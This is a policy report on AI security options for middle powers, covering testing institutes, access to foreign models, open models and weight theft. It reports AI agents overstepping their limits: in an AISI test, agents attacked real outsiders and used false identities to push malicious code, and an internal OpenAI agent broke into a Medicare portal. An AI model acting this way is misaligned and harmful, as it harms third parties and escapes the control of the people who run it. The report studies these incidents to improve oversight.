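AISI has unusually good access to AI models but no legal right to it. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that the major laboratories give it models under voluntary agreements, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) includes OpenAI and Anthropic among these laboratories. AISI extended its co-operation with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026.

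The European Union has the stronger legal position. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to do so, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The EU and France are each members of the international network. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with little money to work out which decision a test could change, then start with quick, cheap tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

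Australia is in between. Its AI Safety Institute contributed to the network's guidance and signed a partnership with AISI in May 2026. The government plans a separate regulator that could evaluate models and impose penalties, but it has not yet introduced the bill in Parliament.

Singapore and Japan have specialised more in testing methods. Together with Britain, they led a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025, described in the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, and part of it ran in nine languages. Singapore's institute has also written about testing a whole system, which includes the model and the software and data around it. Ministries buy whole systems, so testing the model alone may miss faults that affect them.

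Canada's institute favours openness about evaluators' aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous test questions and details of how to defeat safeguards. South Korea is also a member of the network, which met in Seoul in July 2026. India is not listed as a member, though the network scheduled talks at India's AI Impact Summit in early 2026.

A country without privileged access can still test open models and examine how AI systems behave in its own languages and public services. It will mostly depend on AISI and CAISI, or on the Commission if it is an EU member, to test closed models before release.

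### The international network and the British offer

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its co-ordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

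The new name fits what members can agree on. They share methods for measuring AI, and each government decides for itself what to do about the results. The United States also sees the network partly as a place to promote its own approach, and CAISI (2026) says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. A middle power has little reason to expect the network to restrain American developers, but common methods would still let one country rely on another's results.

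On 28 April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK should work more with other middle powers on AI security. She proposed sharing AISI's research and its experience of testing models (*Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, 2026). She said many countries had become interested that month, after AISI confirmed Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could find new software flaws.

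Some of this followed within months, with the agreement with Australia in May, a joint statement with Germany in June and the network's guidance in July. Kendall did not offer partners access to the models, which Britain could hardly grant without the developers' consent. The offer is most useful to a country that already has a few researchers and wants to avoid AISI's early mistakes. Kendall insisted that it would not weaken Britain's relationship with Washington, on which AISI's joint work with CAISI depends.

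### Keeping tests contained

In July 2026 AISI made a mistake that other institutes can learn from. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

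Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen again, because some agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online. The runs were therefore not independent, so they don't meet the assumptions of a Wilson interval.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they had not broken out of the sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving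 the system. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the new models' power. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, since its report mostly lists the institute's own mistakes. AISI is still unsure to what extent the agents could tell that their targets were real.

AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives agents internet access. It is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A new institute could avoid much of the risk by copying the tools an agent needs into the sandbox beforehand and keeping it offline. Some tests would become less realistic, but that is acceptable for an institute that doesn't yet have the staff to watch every run. The institute should also write down the agent's limits. Woodward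 and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends explicit limits for its Kimi K3 model, because the model may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous.

A government has more to lose than a company if a test causes harm. If a state-run agent attacks a hospital abroad during a test, that country's government may not believe it was an accident. An institute should know in advance whom it would call if this happened. After one incident, AISI had to contact the software platform GitHub and other affected parties to explain and clean up.

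### From test results to repairs

A test result protects people only if somebody acts on it. The Kimi K3 assessment, for instance, gives a government reason to check its smaller offices first, since large ministries are more likely to have staff watching for intruders. AISI recommends basic security standards for suppliers, caution with outside code, and signing up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service.

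These measures are still worthwhile against AI-run attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They also cite the NCSC as saying that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Both observations date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and attacks by better models may be harder to detect.

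Defenders can use the same models. AISI's engineers used frontier models to search their own research platform for configuration errors, and a ministry could do this with its websites and databases. The ministry has some advantages over an attacker because it can give the model the source code and let it work without hiding. It should start with a copy of the system, since an agent looking for flaws may damage the system it is testing. If the ministry runs an open model on its own machines, it doesn't have to send the list of flaws to an outside company.

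A ministry that uses AI to search for flaws also needs engineers to repair them and someone with authority to take a system offline. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the real time is several times longer, an agency that installs updates once a month is too slow.

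### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia tested the later stage of this process, when an agency has to act on a warning. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

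| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Security staff see the email |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real |

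OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. The damage was small, but the warning took 83 days to arrive. OpenAI took about 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to send the email. The email then went unread for about 35 hours, more than three times Burke's ten-hour window. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the email nine days after it arrived.

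On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The recommendations also include options for a new criminal offence, which could apply to a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm.

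Australia's prime minister has promised a regulator and a law requiring companies to report AI breaches, but the bill is not due until 2027. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says companies will be required to report, while EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that the review itself creates no duty and sets no start date. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents.

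The government is considering six duties for AI companies, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents quickly
- allow independent evaluation of their models
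- publish their safety frameworks
- respond to changes in standards and rules

A three-day reporting deadline would have cut the 83-day delay by only 26 days if the clock started when the company discovered the incident. Shortening the 54 days before discovery would require better monitoring inside the company, which the first two duties might cover. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. That could encourage honesty, but a company that avoids looking for incidents would have nothing to report.

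Governments also need to improve how they receive reports of AI incidents. A government could publish one address for urgent incidents, staff it at all hours, and tell developers to use it. Sometimes the simplest fix is to take the targeted system offline. Australia has permanently shut down the portal and is moving its public data to another government site, according to *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian report of a Reuters story.

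Services Australia, where the email went unread, was one of the agencies that took part in the review. The government has not published the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how critically the review examined the government's own delay.

### Testing without power over developers

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that an institute with no power over developers changes little. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after two governments had reported that its safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks. The Medicare intruder was an internal OpenAI agent, which a foreign institute would probably never have seen. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

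Testing alone cannot stop a release or force a company to monitor its own experiments, and Australia accepts this in its response. Besides the planned regulator, a parliamentary committee has called for independent safety audits of leading AI companies. It also wants companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, early access to new models. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* summarises the proposals. The early-access requirement would not bind companies that train their models only in other countries, such as the United States.

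Much of the benefit of testing does not depend on the developer's co-operation. A ministry can use the results to patch its systems, turn down an unsafe product or prepare for an open model's abilities. Developers do sometimes co-operate. AISI, for example, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since at least 2025 to find weaknesses in their safeguards.

Voluntary access could make an institute reluctant to offend the companies it depends on. AISI did publish the July incident, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These two publications suggest that AISI can publish unfavourable findings, but they don't prove that it never withholds them. A legal right of access like the EU's would reduce this concern.

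The objection is harder to answer for a small country considering its own full institute. AISI and CAISI publish many of their results, and repeating their hacking tests would add little if the country cannot patch its systems in time. Such a country could begin with a few specialists who read the published results, warn the agencies most at risk, and test how AI systems perform in the local language and on the government's own networks.

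## The case for securing access to foreign models first

A ministry that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do may need a model as good as the attackers'. If a foreign company owns that model, the company's government can cut off the ministry's access. Supporters of an access-first policy see this risk as the main security problem for countries without leading AI developers, ahead of stolen model weights or weak testing.

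### Why access counts as security

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in his February 2026 essay *Import Imperatives* that attackers will have nearly the best AI whatever governments do. They can steal models, get around the safeguards of commercial ones or download open ones. A country that defends itself with weaker AI therefore has a security deficit. Leicht also expects its companies to lose business to better-equipped rivals and its officials to struggle with a flood of AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings.

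He doesn't think middle powers can solve this by building their own frontier models, since even their most ambitious projects aim for the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier. A national developer that cheaply copies the leaders can be a useful backup, but a government may be tempted to protect it by making ministries and companies use inferior tools. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, published the same month, also makes guaranteed access the first priority.

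Woodward and Rogoyski say that weaker models can do much of defenders' work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, though they call a trailing model "a floor, not parity". The best models matter most for finding unknown flaws. When one of them finds a flaw in a widely used browser, the maker's fix protects users everywhere. But nobody abroad is likely to look for flaws in a small country's tax software, so that country needs access to a strong model itself.

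### The order of June 2026

On 13 May 2026 Leicht predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". A month later the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes Mythos 5 as the more capable cybersecurity system on which Fable is built.

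| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Less than two weeks before the order | Anthropic announces that it is extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use either model, and Anthropic withdraws both worldwide |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos |
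| 30 June | The Commerce Department ends the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable starts to return worldwide, with tighter safeguards |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm in Washington, late on a Friday night in Europe. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

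Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish it at the time. Accounts of the reasons for the order differ. Reuters obtained a copy of the letter, which warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to the summary of the Reuters report in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

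The exemptions of 26 June did not clearly help allies. Woodward and Rogoyski name no foreign government among the trusted partners, and DW reports that a small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access to Mythos that week. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including looking for risks proactively. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

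*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the shutdown, describes the loss of allied access as "collateral damage" of domestic American policy. The letter's concern with China and Russia fits this reading, since allies lost the models without being the reason for the order. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski said the order was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to a running model rather than on chips or weights.

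The licence requirement lasted only 18 days, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast a country can lose access, but little evidence of how it would cope with losing it for a year. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case, but they think it will probably happen again, partly because an executive order that same month created a standing process for the US government to review frontier models before release. The government also temporarily held back the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

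### Trading compute for access

Forethought and Leicht both propose that middle powers offer something American AI companies need, above all sites for data centres. The bargain would work roughly like this:

1. The country finds land and electricity for a large data centre and speeds up the permits.
2. An American developer or cloud company installs the chips, with any export licences it needs.
3. The country and the operator protect the site well enough for the developer to keep its best weights there.
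4. In return, the developer guarantees access. Forethought wants the same commercial terms that American companies get, and comparable access for the country's armed forces.
5. The two governments put the guarantee into a wider agreement, under which ministries and private companies can sign their own contracts.

The developer would gain customers and computing capacity. Forethought also thinks data centres abroad would strengthen its hand in disputes with the US government.

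The third step requires weight protection. A host that cannot guard the weights as well as the developer does has less to offer, so a country has a reason to pay for SL3 or SL4 defences even if it has no valuable model of its own.

But strong protection also weakens the host's bargaining position. If the developer holds the decryption keys, the host cannot keep the model running after the developer withdraws it. The host can impose losses on the developer for withdrawing the model, but it cannot prevent the withdrawal.

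Leicht distinguishes three ways in which access can go wrong, and he wants import deals to deal with each one.

| Risk | What happens | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gouged | Prices rise, or the customer gets a weaker version | Contracts and software that make it easy to change suppliers |
| Pinched | The exporter diverts scarce computing capacity to its own needs | Several suppliers with data centres in different places, and some domestic compute |
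| Cut off | The exporter or its government ends access | High-security data centres for national security work, and a weaker allied developer as a fallback |

Leicht says a country cannot remove the third risk entirely, because running its whole economy on its own models would bankrupt it in peacetime.

Forethought suggests that countries could also gain influence by using American AI so widely that its developers would lose a lot by leaving, buying shares in those developers, and supporting American foreign policy. If Washington still refused access, Forethought thinks they should be willing to turn to China and sell it their chips and chipmaking equipment. Leicht thinks the United States should remain the preferred partner. American export rules also weaken the threat to sell to China, because they cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. A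 Dutch or Japanese company might not be free to sell to China even if its government wanted it to.

As a backup, Forethought wants middle powers to insist that any American superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack or dominate them. It acknowledges that this would bind the United States only if Americans could never retrain or replace the system, which would mean giving an AI lasting power. Forethought also admits that such an arrangement may seem insane to the US government and would be very hard for other countries to verify.

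### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of an access deal depends on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie co-authors set out four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The scenarios are based on the speed of progress and the *frontier premium*, the gap between the best models and open or other cheap ones.

In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the gap between the best models and the rest is large. Developers learn to stop rivals from training imitations on their models' answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has both the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models. Carnegie advises some middle powers in this world to hold a position in the AI supply chain, or create some other mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

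In the table below, the first row gives Carnegie's advice, and the other three are inferences from the two variables.

| Progress | Frontier premium | What a country should put first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Supply-chain leverage, and access guarantees backed by it |
| Slow | Large | Access guarantees for the most sensitive uses, with more time to negotiate them |
| Fast | Small | Rapid adoption, because a cheap model soon matches the best one |
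| Slow | Small | Adoption and low prices, because there are many suppliers |

The case for putting access first is strong in the first two rows of the table and weak in the last two. The best closed models still clearly outperformed Kimi K3 at hacking in July 2026, but the gap is probably much smaller for translation or office work. A government could therefore negotiate hard for access for its cyber defenders and let most ministries use whichever model is cheapest.

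Carnegie expects supply-chain leverage to help most in the areas where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers. But such leverage takes a long time to build. Carnegie's own example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

### Whether a contract can bind a government

A company's promise of access holds only until its government forbids that access. Anthropic complied with the June order the day it arrived. In a statement, it disagreed with the reasons for the order but said that governments should be able to block unsafe AI models through a fair and transparent legal process. A customer can't expect even a sympathetic developer to promise to ignore such an order.

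Keeping the model in a local data centre would not have helped. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it applied to copies already abroad. They say users usually had no contractual remedy. A contract can still require the supplier to give notice, where the law allows it, and to help the customer move to another supplier. These terms protect a customer quite well against a price rise but poorly against a security order.

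An agreement between governments could do more. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access ends, much as countries negotiate security of supply in energy and defence. In February, Leicht considered the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States perhaps the closest thing to the framework he wants, but it had already stalled. In June he wrote that no interdependence or economic incentive truly binds the current US administration.

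Satellite navigation shows that allies don't fully trust such assurances. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Countries can't easily do the same with AI, because a frontier model needs replacing every few months. With a written agreement, cutting off access would at least break a known promise and cause some diplomatic damage, and allied governments would have a contact to call before the cut-off took effect.

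### Leverage or a target

A data centre gives its host some power over the company that uses it, because a large site is slow and expensive to move. The host can use that power in disputes over prices or its share of the computing time.

A host country has much less power over the US government. In June, Washington accepted the worldwide withdrawal of a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people were using. Losing one foreign site would probably have mattered less. The deal that ended the controls was also between Washington and Anthropic, in return for security commitments. Hosting might help a country shorten a cut-off, but the June case gives little reason to think it would prevent one.

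In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that economic ties are enough only while AI remains a mainly civilian technology. Once governments treat AI as a security matter, he thinks countries also need strategic leverage. The main weakness of the bargain is that data centres provide the most influence in commercial disputes, while Washington is most likely to restrict the access that matters for national security.

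Hosting data centres can also attract attacks. Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres even though the centres served customers on different sides of international disputes. The risk is much lower at a site far from any likely enemy.

Some critics think that hosting increases dependence even in peacetime. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that Europe would offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to American companies and end up more firmly under their control. Chatham House argues more mildly that countries that align with a superpower get the best technology quickly but have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. A host can reduce its dependence by reserving some of the site's chips for its own use and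 keeping the right to run other developers' models on them. It would need to negotiate this before construction starts, while the company still wants the permits.

### Countries with little to trade

A country with no spare electricity and no companies in the chip supply chain cannot offer this bargain. Wide adoption of foreign models gives it little leverage either, because a developer would barely notice losing a small market. Few small governments could buy enough shares to influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

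A country without leading AI developers may have something else that is scarce. In an interview recorded on 19 June 2026, Leicht told Tom Reed that AI-designed medicines would still need people to test them and factories to make them. The same applies to robots and military equipment. A country with good clinical trials or precision manufacturing could become a useful partner. However, this would take years, and the United States would have a reason to build the same industries at home.

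Small countries can also negotiate as a group. A regional bloc offers developers a larger market and can share one secure data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the European Union's joint supercomputers as a working example of shared capacity. For a government with neither partners nor money, they recommend basic cyber security, which they think almost certainly buys more protection per pound today than training models does.

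### Woodward and Rogoyski's layers

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that access matters but do not want a country to depend on one guarantee. They recommend several layers of protection:

- negotiated guarantees of access
- data centres at home that can run models for government and essential services
- open models as a fallback
- capacity shared with other countries
- training and keeping skilled people
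- basic cyber security

Proponents estimate that the domestic data centres would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for a serious attempt to build frontier models. Organisations that run essential services would use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, keep an open model ready on local machines, and regularly practise switching between them. If a supplier then withdrew access, as happened in June, these organisations would have a weaker service instead of none.

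The advice about suppliers may conflict with the first layer. The US government could ask other countries to limit co-operation with China, as it did with the United Arab Emirates, so a ministry that uses a Chinese supplier as a backup might lose its access to American models. Using two American suppliers would avoid that problem, but a single US government order could cut off both. The fallback on local machines is therefore the most important part of the plan, since it is the only part that does not need a foreign government's continuing permission.

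Britain has a well-funded testing institute and the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts, but a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Despite this investment, the June withdrawal affected British users like everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining risk for a country like Britain is mainly diplomatic.

### Pooling what middle powers have

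The most ambitious option is for a group of allied democracies to build their own frontier model, which Leicht told Reed they could do for about $500 billion over four years. He roughly estimates that it would need three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and the project would probably have to start with American coding agents. The US government could withhold both the chips and the agents, or retaliate over trade or intelligence sharing. Leicht considers an allied model the only sure way to avoid being cut off, but he doubts that it will be built, and he expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the price.

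Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more modest joint effort. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the most expensive parts, such as large training runs and computing centres, and each country would decide how to use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and transport, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price. Access would be proportional to each member's contribution, which could include money, energy, data or a promise to buy.

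Public purchasing is the most practical part of the proposal. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1 per cent of that to the group's products would provide €20 billion a year, twice the total public funding offered for Europe's planned AI "gigafactories". Firm orders would also let companies borrow. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders and a company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had neither and produced no serious competitor to the American providers.

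Unlike Forethought, Brookings does not want Europe, Japan and South Korea to use American companies' need for their memory chips, materials and lithography machines as leverage. It thinks threats would provoke the confrontation the group is trying to avoid, and that making the mutual dependence more visible would be enough to restrain Washington. The June order casts some doubt on this, because the same dependence existed then and did not restrain Washington. Nobody has tested open threats, though, and they could well have made things worse.

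Even a polite coalition might annoy the United States. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that says countries cannot combine Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target is a Chinese-led organisation, but Brookings warns that the wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

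The coalition would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but Brookings expects the most plausible European and national sources to provide tens of billions. Brookings suggests starting small, with a few governments and companies funding a project around Noetra, a Japanese venture that develops models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so even this first project would need American permission.

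## The case for relying on open models

Noetra needs American permission to buy its chips, but anyone with a copy of Kimi K3 on their own machines can keep using it without permission. Because of this difference, supporters of open models think most countries would gain more from using weights that anyone can download than from guarding weights that few of them possess.

### What a downloaded copy offers

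Once a country has downloaded a model, the developer cannot withdraw it, raise its price or swap it for a different version. Requests stay on the country's own computers, so a tax office can use the model on confidential records. Engineers can test the model as often as they like. They can also adapt it to a local language, which Woodward and Rogoyski expect to cost less than $10 million per model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists many of the same benefits, although its main subject is hacking.

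Inspection has limits, though. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often publish a model's weights but withhold the training data and much of the code. Outsiders can measure how such a model behaves but cannot rebuild it, and they may miss a hidden flaw that someone trained into it.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the shortage of computing power. Most countries cannot train a large model, but many can run one that someone else has trained. Those without advanced chips can download smaller versions that run on ordinary servers. They would lose some capability, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips catch up with the frontier within a year.

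Gomes also argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe, because people who lost legal access to capable models would turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services or smuggled chips, which are harder for regulators to monitor. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both show people getting around bans, but neither concerns a ban on open weights, so they support the argument only indirectly.

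### The industry statement of 24 July 2026

In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open models alarmed many American companies. Some responded with a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft and NVIDIA both published. Its 25 initial signatories included Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 by 2 August.

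Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the statement as arguing that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks and rehearse their response. It also argues that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders could not inspect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added that open models "enable sovereignty", according to Fortune (2026).

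Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face distributes the weights. The statement is also about American leadership, which may not always suit other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying against Chinese open models that same week, but OpenAI later signed the statement.

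The security argument for open models has at least one real example. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend them. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both views. Papadatos's point applies to most organisations a government has to protect, since few have engineers like Hugging Face's.

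### Keeping the weights and the machines to run them

A website that offers a model for download can close as easily as an online service. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights in their own countries, along with enough chips to run them. They note similar advice in a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which tells US national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and keep control of the systems they depend on.

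Chips are the main expense in running an open model. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. The Little Tech Association, an American start-up group, notes in a letter that most users will reach models of this size through cloud companies even when the weights are public. A ministry that does this again depends on a supplier that can cut it off, although it can move the same model to another supplier.

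Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, but warns that open models can still create dependence. A country with a stored copy of a model still depends on the developer for the next version and, in most cases, on American companies for chips.

### How far open models trail

If open models soon match every closed one, protecting a closed model's weights only briefly delays the spread of its abilities. Advocates of open models and advocates of weight protection disagree mainly about how long that delay lasts.

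Epoch AI measures general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or 8 points. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It treated the leading model as not clearly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

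This test favors open models. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher by Epoch AI's best estimate. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. It also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

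AISI tested only hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

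The range of four to seven months describes only the best open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it made less progress than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when new.

| Estimate | Ability | How far the best open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
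| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Differences in method make it hard to identify a trend across the table. AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed since 2025, but it does not claim that this will continue. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI says it cannot predict from its results whether open models will make similar advances. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

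### What a thief gains

Suppose a thief copies a closed model's weights and an equally capable open model appears some months later. The thief's head start is:

head start = lag − age of the model when stolen

The age is the time since the model's public release, so it is negative if the theft happens before release. The 24-month column is hypothetical and shows what would happen if closed models pulled much further ahead of open ones.

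| Time of the theft | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 months | 9 months | 26 months |
| On release | 4 months | 7 months | 24 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 4 months | 21 months |
| Six months after release | None | 1 month | 18 months |

If open models continue to trail closed ones by as much as they do today, someone who steals a closed model three months after its release will have it one to four months before a comparable open model is available. This is the best argument for making weight protection a lower priority. A small country that spent its whole security budget on SL5 would get little for its money if anyone could soon download an equally capable model.

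A gap of a few months can still matter to defenders. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. An agency that installs updates once a month would get four rounds of updates in four months. However, publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

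The table also understates the value of protection, because it covers only one theft. The same building, staff and encryption guard every new model. An intruder who stayed in the system undetected could copy each one and remain four to seven months ahead of anyone relying on open models. Good protection therefore keeps attackers that far behind continually, and its yearly cost should be compared with the value of that delay.

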